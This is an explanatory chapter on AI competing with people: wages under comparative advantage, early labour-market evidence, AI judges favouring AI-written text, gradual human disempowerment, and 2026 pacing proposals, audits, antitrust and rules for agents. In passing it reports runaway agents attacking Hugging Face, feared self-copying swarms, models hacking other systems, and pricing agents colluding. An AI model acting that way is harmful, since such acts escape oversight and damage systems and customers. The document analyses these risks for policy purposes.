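In the experiments on selection, AI systems competed only with each other, but they also compete with people, most directly for work. The economic theory of comparative advantage suggests that people could still find work even if an AI system did every job faster and better. David Ricardo used the theory in 1817 to explain why a country can gain from trade even if its partner produces everything more efficiently.

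Suppose that in an hour, an AI instance (one running copy of a model) can write 25 reports or draw 100 circuit designs, while a person can write one report or draw one design. The AI is faster at both, but it gives up four designs for each report it writes, while the person gives up only one. If the person writes one more report and the AI writes one fewer, the number of reports stays the same and they produce three more designs in total, so the person still has something useful to sell.

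### Forty cents an hour

Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee people a wage they can live on. If anyone can rent another AI instance for $10 an hour, and it writes 25 reports in that hour, each report costs $0.40. A person who writes one equally good report an hour can't earn more than $0.40 an hour, because an employer would otherwise use the AI. A minimum wage above that wouldn't help, since the employer would then use the AI instead of hiring anyone.

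This calculation assumes that there are always more instances to rent. Suppose instead that computing power is so scarce that every instance is busy drawing designs worth $10 each. An hour of an instance's time is then worth $1,000. If it spends that hour writing 25 reports instead, each report costs $40, so a person can earn up to $40 an hour. Scarcity has raised the limit on the wage a hundredfold, even though the AI is just as capable.

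Computing power is scarce today, as Anthropic found when it had to buy some at short notice, but scarcity makes it profitable to build more. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the total mental work AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. If the supply of AI work grows faster than the valuable uses for it, the price of an hour of AI time falls, and so does the most a person can charge for the same work.

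Some customers will still want a person. Many people watch human chess players even though programs easily beat them, and a patient may prefer a human nurse. Customers' budgets, rather than the price of AI, limit pay in these jobs. If the AI owners in a town earn $10 million a year and spend a tenth of it on human service, 1,000 workers would share $1 million, or $1,000 each. The workers can also serve one another, but that brings in no money to buy food and energy from outside the group.

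Even a wage of $0.40 an hour need not mean poverty if prices fall as well. When the wage was $20, an hour's work bought one $20 report, and it still buys one if the report now sells for $0.40. But AI can't make more land, so rents may not fall in the same way. If a room still rents for $1,000 a month, paying for it would take 2,500 hours of work instead of 50, and a month has only about 730 hours.

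Competition from AI systems could also raise rents. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems might outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, especially if the systems can use these resources more productively. They cite the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who argued in 2018 that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and let people move into more complex ones, whereas AI could replace people in almost all mental work.

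Kulveit and colleagues present a simple model, inspired by simulations by Korinek and Suh, in which wages grow early in automation and then collapse before it is complete. As long as production needs people for many tasks, better machines make those tasks more valuable. When only a few such tasks are left, the whole workforce competes for them. Wages could therefore rise for years before collapsing, so rising pay today doesn't rule out a later collapse, and the prediction is hard to test in advance.

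### Jobs and pay so far

The best-known evidence of harm to workers comes from the records of ADP, a large American payroll company. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used these records to study occupations that are highly exposed to AI, meaning AI can do many of their tasks. After ChatGPT's release, employment in these occupations fell by 16% relative to less exposed occupations among workers aged 22 to 25, but stayed stable among experienced workers. The changes were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than just help with them.

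The update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, found that the gap had widened to 19% by August 2026, but found no mass loss of jobs across the economy. UA.News' *Goldman Sachs finds longer job searches after AI-related layoffs* reported that the researchers linked the gap mainly to reduced hiring, so the people affected are mostly those who were never hired.

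These are correlations, as one of the three researchers stressed in a July presentation, *AI and Labor Market Trends* (2026). Critics have attributed the pattern to high interest rates, earlier overhiring by technology companies and remote work, according to Fortune (2026). The pattern remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out technology companies and jobs that people can do from home, which weakens the overhiring and remote work explanations.

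The timing is harder to explain, because the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022, almost a year before ChatGPT came out, according to a study described in the Russian article *Рынок труда отреагировал на ИИ ещё до запуска ChatGPT* (2026). In Denmark, early-career jobs in exposed occupations also declined, but firms that adopted AI did not drive the decline, according to RFBerlin's summary of *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. The Danish data don't fit the simplest explanation, that companies adopt AI and then stop hiring beginners, though some firms may have stopped hiring because they expected to use AI later.

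Several other studies found little or no effect:

- Humlum and Vestergaard, who carried out the Danish study, ruled out effects larger than 2% on earnings or working hours two years after ChatGPT's release.
- Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in unemployment among recent American graduates in the summer of 2026, compared with older graduates or young people without degrees.
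- *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) found no decline in total US payroll through early 2026, and no sign that more exposed industries were doing worse. It also points out that these data would look the same whether AI had no effect or was only spreading slowly.
- Pew Research Center's *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (2026) found that men's employment had grown about 24% more in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed, while women's growth was about the same in both.

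Studies disagree about whether AI raises or lowers pay. According to Business Today's *US jobs paradox*, the job website Indeed found that advertised pay in jobs exposed to AI had risen 5.7% relative to other jobs since ChatGPT, or 2.4% after accounting for seniority. But *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) found that real wage growth had fallen by 6.7% in the occupations where people use Claude most, with the largest losses among the lowest paid. Advertisements cover only new openings, and the two studies measured exposure differently, so each finding may be correct for its own data.

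Employers cited AI in 116,175 announced US job cuts through August 2026, about 22% of the total. Companies that cite AI often have other reasons for the cuts too. Goldman Sachs estimated that people laid off since 2025 from jobs exposed to AI took about a month longer to find work than other laid-off workers, according to UA.News.

The evidence so far suggests that AI may be making it harder for young people to start certain careers, but hasn't had a large effect on workers in general. It can't show what would happen once an AI instance could do a whole job for $10 an hour, because most companies still used AI only for parts of jobs during the years studied.

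### When an AI does the choosing

A person can also lose a contest because an AI system judges it. People increasingly ask AI assistants to recommend products or screen job applicants, and these assistants may prefer text that an AI wrote.

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, showed language models two descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one by a person and one by an AI, and asked which item they would recommend. The models saw each pair in both orders, because some tend to pick whatever comes first. An AI's description might simply be better, so the researchers also asked people to choose. These are the shares of choices that went to the AI-written text:

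| Item | AI judges, text by GPT-4 | Human judges, text by GPT-4 | AI judges, text by GPT-3.5 | Human judges, text by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Films | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

The difference is very large for products and much smaller for papers and films. The human figures come from only 13 research assistants, so they are rough. *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* (Yu, 2025) objects that the models may not have been responding to AI authorship as such. If they were responding to a style, a human seller could learn to imitate it or have an AI rewrite the advertisement.

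That rewrite would probably work with most AI judges. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalyzed 21,828 of the choices to see whether models prefer their own writing over other models'. They chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than their general preferences would predict, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The analysis would probably have detected a difference of 3.4 points or more. Models seem to share a preference for AI-written text, so a person who writes without AI is at a disadvantage with all of them.

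In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had several models write their own versions of 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI tools were common. On the researchers' measure, the major models' bias toward their own version over the human one ranged from 67% to 82%. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés. When models compared their own résumés with those by other models, DeepSeek-V3 strongly preferred its own, while GPT-4o had no consistent preference.

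Telling the model to ignore where a résumé came from, or adding the votes of several smaller models, reduced the bias against human-written résumés by 17% to 63%.

The disadvantage may also be smaller when the judge has better information. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) compared letters that 11 models wrote for 500 candidates, with nine models as judges. The favorite writer's average advantage was 0.45 points on a 10-point scale when judges saw only the letter, and 0.12 when they also saw the candidate's CV. But in the worst pairing of models, about two of every 25 strong candidates still lost their place because of the choice of writer. Letters by small models that applicants can run on a laptop for free did worst.

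Laurito and colleagues call the price of access to a good model a "gate tax" on people who want to avoid such discrimination. AI wrote all the letters in Pagan and colleagues' experiment, so the experiment can't show how people who pay nothing and write their own letters would do.

AI systems that choose who does a task may also prefer AI to people. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) describes models that rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms. But when they had to choose who would make a prediction, they tended to pick the algorithm, even if the human expert had done better. Smaller models made this mistake more often. If companies let such models assign work, people could lose jobs they still do better than AI.

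### What if institutions no longer need people?

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument from individual jobs to whole societies. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting or by boycotting a company. They also do so partly because they depend on people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

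If AI takes over these roles, the second reason disappears and the first gets weaker. A strike does little harm to a company that can replace the strikers overnight. Competition pushes toward this outcome, because a company that keeps people in every decision, like the freight broker who kept checking quotes, loses business to faster rivals. All of this could happen without any AI system seeking power or disobeying its owner.

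About 60% of US GDP goes to workers, and about 70% is consumer spending. Companies mostly make what people want because people have money, and most people get it by working. If wages shrink, companies will instead make things for whoever has the money, which could be the owners of AI, or other automated companies that buy chips and electricity.

Economic power can then weaken the other two systems. Companies that no longer depend on workers can lobby against rules that protect workers, and pay for campaigns that make replacing them seem normal. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the tobacco industry, which spent money for decades to influence laws and public attitudes.

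Culture can be described as an evolving collection of ideas, customs and art. Until now every idea has needed people to spread it, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss ideas could remove this limit. An early example is "Sydney", an emotional and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People posted their conversations with it online, the posts became training data, and later models from other companies could adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but the personality survived partly because models can easily reproduce it.

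By shaping culture, AI systems could also change what people demand from companies and governments. Voters who get their news from AI systems may not hear about a loss of human control, and those who love an AI companion may oppose limits on what it can do.

Governments need people's taxes and cooperation. Even a dictator needs soldiers and police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd, but automated forces might not refuse. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and can listen less to their citizens. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might do the same. With AI surveillance, it could also stop protests before they begin, control what people read and take their property.

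Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of three systems (the economy, culture and the state) to fix another can create a new weakness. For example, if a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, people can afford food, but they depend on a government that no longer depends on them. If the government also protects them from manipulative AI, it gains power over what they see and hear.

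### Can rights outlast usefulness?

If human shareholders owned every AI company, all the profits would still go to people, who could live on them even if nobody had a job. Most retired people already earn little or nothing from work, but they have savings and pensions, and politicians want their votes. Norway has remained a democracy even though it has earned a great deal from oil.

These examples show that people can keep rights and influence without being economically useful. But retired people live among workers who expect to retire, and Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still needs its workers. Ownership is also very unequal, so people with only their labor to sell would depend on others' generosity or on the government. And shares are worth little unless courts and police enforce their owners' rights.

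Laws can long outlast the conditions that produced them, partly because many people believe in them and many others rely on them. Kulveit and colleagues think elections might continue but lose much of their meaning, as politicians turn to AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. No one knows how quickly that would happen. Judges and civil servants already rely on experts they can't fully check, and this hasn't made elections meaningless.

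Another objection is that if AI systems do what people want, they could help people notice the problem and resist. An honest AI adviser could tell voters that they were losing influence, and could help millions of people negotiate an agreement. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends building such tools soon, but warns that some decisions will come before highly capable AI can help with them. For example, it argues that an agreement to share power may be possible only if people work on it before AI progress speeds up dramatically.

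Kulveit and colleagues reply that the benefits of handing over control would be much easier to see than the harms. The economy would be growing, crime might fall and public services might improve. Even people who saw the danger would have reasons to continue, because a company or country that stopped alone would fall behind. As with Critch's production web, honest advice wouldn't remove that pressure by itself, but it could give voters and governments a reason to act.

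The argument for gradual disempowerment also depends on AI becoming better and cheaper than people at nearly everything, including management and government. If people are still needed for even a modest share of important work, they keep some of the bargaining power that Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose.

### Earning less, deciding less, going without

Falling wages are the mildest of three possible losses. Someone who loses their job but receives $80,000 a year in dividends or public payments can still live comfortably, though they may lose a sense of purpose.

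People could also become richer while deciding less, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. They compare this to what has happened to many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever, but whose cultures have little influence in the countries around them. Employment figures wouldn't show this loss. Researchers would have to measure, for example, how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money they spend without supervision.

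At worst, people could lose the resources they need to live, which Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment. Suppose a government pays every household $100,000 a year, and AI makes entertainment and advice almost free. If automated companies bid up the price of land and energy until a household's food, housing and heating cost $120,000 a year, the household can't afford all three, even though it spends almost nothing on entertainment and advice.

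It would take much more than mass unemployment for AI systems to outcompete people. AI companies would have to want enormous amounts of land and energy, and governments would have to let them outbid people for both. A government could prevent this by reserving enough farmland and electricity for people, and voters would have strong reason to demand that it do so. The danger is greatest if people have already lost the power to influence their governments.

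## What could change the terms of the competition?

People can still influence their governments, and in the second half of 2026 many of those who build AI asked governments to act. The measures they proposed, along with several older ones, work in different ways. Some change what a company gains by hurrying or what its rivals can find out. Others change who may compete, or how AI systems copy and improve themselves.

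### The industry asks for brakes

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that every company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing frontier AI development. More than 1,200 people signed, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

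The signatories wanted the ability to slow AI development but agreed on little else. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know what form the tools for doing so should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought slowing development might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to reacting in panic during a crisis.

On September 12, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for the slowdown itself. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Two things changed his mind: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's runaway agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. An extra year or two of safety work, he argued, could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

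1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of an employee.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and take seriously the difficulty of verifying them.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, called the essay the "right path forward", Business Standard reported. He had already proposed an industry body that would test models before release and might eventually coordinate a slowdown. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right" but added that research was unlikely to slow, although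 companies could withhold new abilities from the public.

Musk's version would leave much of the problem in place, because a company that keeps a model from its customers can still use it to build the next one.

### What six companies signed

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page statement of voluntary commitments. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

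Each company promised four layers of oversight: controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The controls should also keep models from hacking other systems. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that the companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and wrote that it might later make sense to turn the commitments into law.

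Nobody can enforce the accord in court, although Trump called it "morally binding". It contains no penalties, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it names no common auditor or testing method. Two companies could therefore both comply even if one had a much easier test. The accord also doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. At the signing, Trump said that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place.

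Gan applied the model of three racing companies to the accord and concluded that it would not slow them, because each would still gain as much by going faster. The audits could reduce risk by improving safety work, but the companies would offset part of that reduction by speeding up. If safety research became 25% more productive and the companies kept to the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But they would raise the share of computing power they spend on making AI more capable from 50% to 61%, so the chance would fall only to 66%. Putting the four layers into law would make them binding, but each company would still choose its own speed.

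This analysis doesn't cover everything an audit can do. For example, an auditor who notices that test agents have internet access might prevent an accident without affecting anyone's research budget.

Even a binding limit would achieve much less if it had to be short. In Gan's main scenario, a common rule that can delay the final milestone by at most 12 months reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%, while a rule without a deadline reduces it to 6%. So the "year or two" that Amodei wants could be well worth having but still leave a great deal of danger.

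### Making haste less profitable

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) outlines a law that would require developers to assess the risks of a new model, admit outside evaluators and submit to testing by government agencies or organizations those agencies license. Authorities could block models that became too capable without matching improvements in safety, and a speed limit would keep AI from improving itself without restraint.

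The power to block a model's release changes the payoffs directly, as a fine on early releases does, because a company earns nothing from a product it can't sell. But this power depends on tests to identify which models to block, and the tests can miss rare disasters.

Existing rules are weaker than this or apply only in some places:

- **California.** SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety policies, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* described a 15-day deadline for the reports. A violation can cost up to $1 million, which Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.
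- **The European Union.** Under the AI Act, developers of the most powerful general models have to test and secure them and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue, or about $2 billion for a company that earns $68 billion a year.
- **The US government.** An executive order asks developers to submit certain models for a voluntary review 30 days before release. It doesn't require licenses or let the government stop a release, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*.

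Amodei's federal law is only a proposal, but he also announced that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay, which was meant to give the company time to improve security and alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that he called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% that day. Many things move a share price, but investors clearly didn't treat the delay as a disaster.

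By a rough estimate based on Gan's figures, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 74% if one of three racing companies reached the final milestone six weeks late and its rivals didn't react. It would fall to about 72% if all three were six weeks late. How Anthropic uses the delay probably matters more than the delay itself. The company has moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, according to ANI's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*.

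Amodei also believes that a company can change its rivals' payoffs by setting an example, in what he calls a "race to the top". When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but sees two problems. Candidates may praise a practice mainly because they want to fit in at Anthropic. And to influence its rivals this way, Anthropic has to stay near the front, which also encourages them to build more powerful AI sooner.

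### Letting rivals see

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing at intermediate levels of danger lasts only if firms notice quickly when a rival speeds up. Developers know little about each other. OpenAI has complained that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether competitors follow similar standards. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

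Outside evaluators can help with this. Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, review internal data and interview employees. METR estimated that the ability of Anthropic's models to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Competitors could hardly have learned that from product launches, but the news might also lead them to cut corners if they think the next model will decide the race. The accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results, and unpublished audits won't reassure rivals.

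On the day Amodei published his second essay, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold, and OpenAI argued that common standards would keep careful companies from falling behind their competitors. The thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next word of a text, and OpenAI promised to publish its own figures.

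A shared measure would make it easier to tell whether a rival had broken an agreement. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* describes serious gaps in OpenAI's proposal. Perplexity is hard to compare between companies, and it misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures because OpenAI calculates them on private code. The proposal also doesn't settle where the first limit should be, who would verify it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Amodei would leave those decisions to the law, while OpenAI's essay relies on agreement among developers.

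### When does a safety pact become a cartel?

Competition authorities have reason to be suspicious of an agreement between rivals to test their AI systems for longer, because it has the same form as an agreement to fix prices. American courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal regardless of any benefits. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. Gan notes that Justice Department guidance applies the rule of reason to qualifying joint research and to the development of standards.

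No court has ruled on a pact to slow down AI, but the general principles suggest roughly the following:

| Agreement between AI developers | Likely treatment in the United States |
|---|---|
| Sharing ways to stop models from hacking | Rule of reason, with little risk |
| A common safety test | Rule of reason, with more risk if the test shuts out a competitor |
| A joint limit on research speed or release dates | Uncertain, because it resembles an agreement to restrict output |
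| A minimum price for using a model | Illegal |

An agreement among companies to slow down may violate antitrust law even if their intentions are good. In 1978 the US Supreme Court decided a case about a professional society that had banned its engineers from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The court replied that competitors can't defend such a ban by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

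This is probably why Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Congress could create an exemption, or regulators could explain in advance what they will allow. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) discusses both legislation and regulatory guidance. A government could also impose the speed limit itself. Companies that obey a law aren't making a pact, and American law generally lets competitors lobby together for such a limit.

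A pacing agreement among AI developers would need the government's support. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) reported that Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, told antitrust enforcers in March 2026 to be wary of intervening in AI. He considered the market healthy because at least five developers kept "leapfrogging" each other. A pacing agreement would deliberately reduce that leapfrogging.

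A common rule might not hurt customers. In Gan's model, it moves computing power from research to serving customers, who could get more use out of today's models but would wait longer for better ones. Gan's model has no prices, so it can't show which effect is larger. An exemption is easiest to justify if it covers only safety and speed and leaves the companies free to compete on price.

### Who benefits from the rules?

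Rules can also protect established companies from cheaper competitors. In 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Jones, 2025, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*). Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, found the timing of the calls for pacing "very suspicious" because Chinese open models were undercutting American ones on price. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, warned against letting the companies form a "safety cartel". Loke and von Thun also thought the companies' fears were genuine, according to *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* in Tom's Hardware.

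Anthropic's answer is to regulate only the largest developers. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the company's June 2026 framework would apply to companies that train models with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and also exceed a financial threshold, such as $500 million in AI revenue. Amodei also opposes letting a federal law replace stricter state laws, and says that compliance shouldn't shield a company from lawsuits. A company that wanted only protection would probably ask for one weak national rule and immunity from liability.

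This protects small start-ups, but it doesn't settle the argument about open models. A large Chinese developer could exceed the thresholds, and once it has published a model's weights, it can't withdraw the model if a regulator finds a danger. A rule that developers must be able to withdraw their models would therefore exclude open models, even without naming them. The rule could still be justified, because hobbyists already distribute versions of open models that no longer refuse harmful requests. Von Thun proposes that public authorities define the standards, as the EU does, so that the companies don't decide who counts as safe.

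Another objection is that a slowdown would give China the lead. Trump rejected a slowdown. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, China's Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Beijing has some reason to be suspicious, since Amodei does want to keep the controls on chip exports.

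Amodei's main reply is that the United States can delay somewhat without falling behind because it is 6 to 12 months ahead. But others catch up once the delay equals the lead. If American companies were nine months ahead and halved their speed while Chinese companies kept theirs, the lead would disappear after 18 months. The Americans would have gained nine months for safety work, less than the year or two Amodei hopes for.

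The American lead might last longer if Chinese developers depend heavily on distilling American models, because a slowdown in the US would then leave them less to copy. Otherwise, the full delay requires either tighter export controls, which make an agreement with China harder, or an agreement that China has reason to trust. So far, the talks have produced a channel for reporting incidents but no commitment to slow down.

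### Rules for competing agents

Pacing would directly affect only a few developers. The freight brokers and online shops need rules for what agents do once thousands of owners deploy them, and existing law covers this unevenly.

Courts can make owners pay for their agents' mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about a discount. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Since January 2026, California law has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

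Holding competitors liable for the damage they cause may not be enough to end a race. The freight brokers dropped their checks even though they bore the full cost of every error. Liability also doesn't help when nobody can find an agent's owner.

AI agents could carry a credential that names the person or company responsible for them, much as a truck carries a license plate. Since 2019, California has banned people from using bots to mislead customers or voters about whether they are dealing with a machine. The law doesn't require bots to name their owners, and a general requirement for agents to do so is still a proposal. Criminals wouldn't register their agents, so the scheme would work only if banks, shops and other services refused to deal with unregistered ones. That would give whoever issued the credentials power over who may trade.

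Competition law works well when agents make an explicit deal, but poorly when they can coordinate without one. Even when the deal is explicit, as with the vending machine agents' minimum price, an owner who didn't know about it might deny having agreed to anything.

California has gone a little further. Since January 2026 it has banned using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and coercing other businesses into adopting the prices such an algorithm recommends. These bans would probably still not cover agents that arrive at high prices independently.

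A regulator could instead limit what pricing agents see. But visible prices helped sellers keep prices high in Bichler and colleagues' experiments, while they pushed bids down in the simulated job market. A general ban on sharing prices could therefore help customers in one market and hurt them in another, so regulators would have to test the agents under each market's conditions.

Rules against uncontrolled copying are the least developed. The ban on releasing self-replicating agents and the thresholds for agents that could evolve are still proposals. The White House accord comes closest to addressing the problem, with its voluntary promise to keep models from hacking into other systems, where they might copy themselves.

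Amodei's proposed speed limit would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic has voluntarily begun to observe a 14-day wait. Suppose a company needs three months to build each model and can't start on the next until the wait is over. A 90-day wait would cut its output from four models a year to two, while a 14-day wait would still allow more than three.

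People could use the wait to look for dangerous traits before the next generation inherits them. But a developer could avoid the wait by making many improvements, each too small to count as significant, unless the law also limited their total. The wait would also do little about a model whose weights are public, since anyone with enough computing power could start using it to build a successor the day the weights were released.
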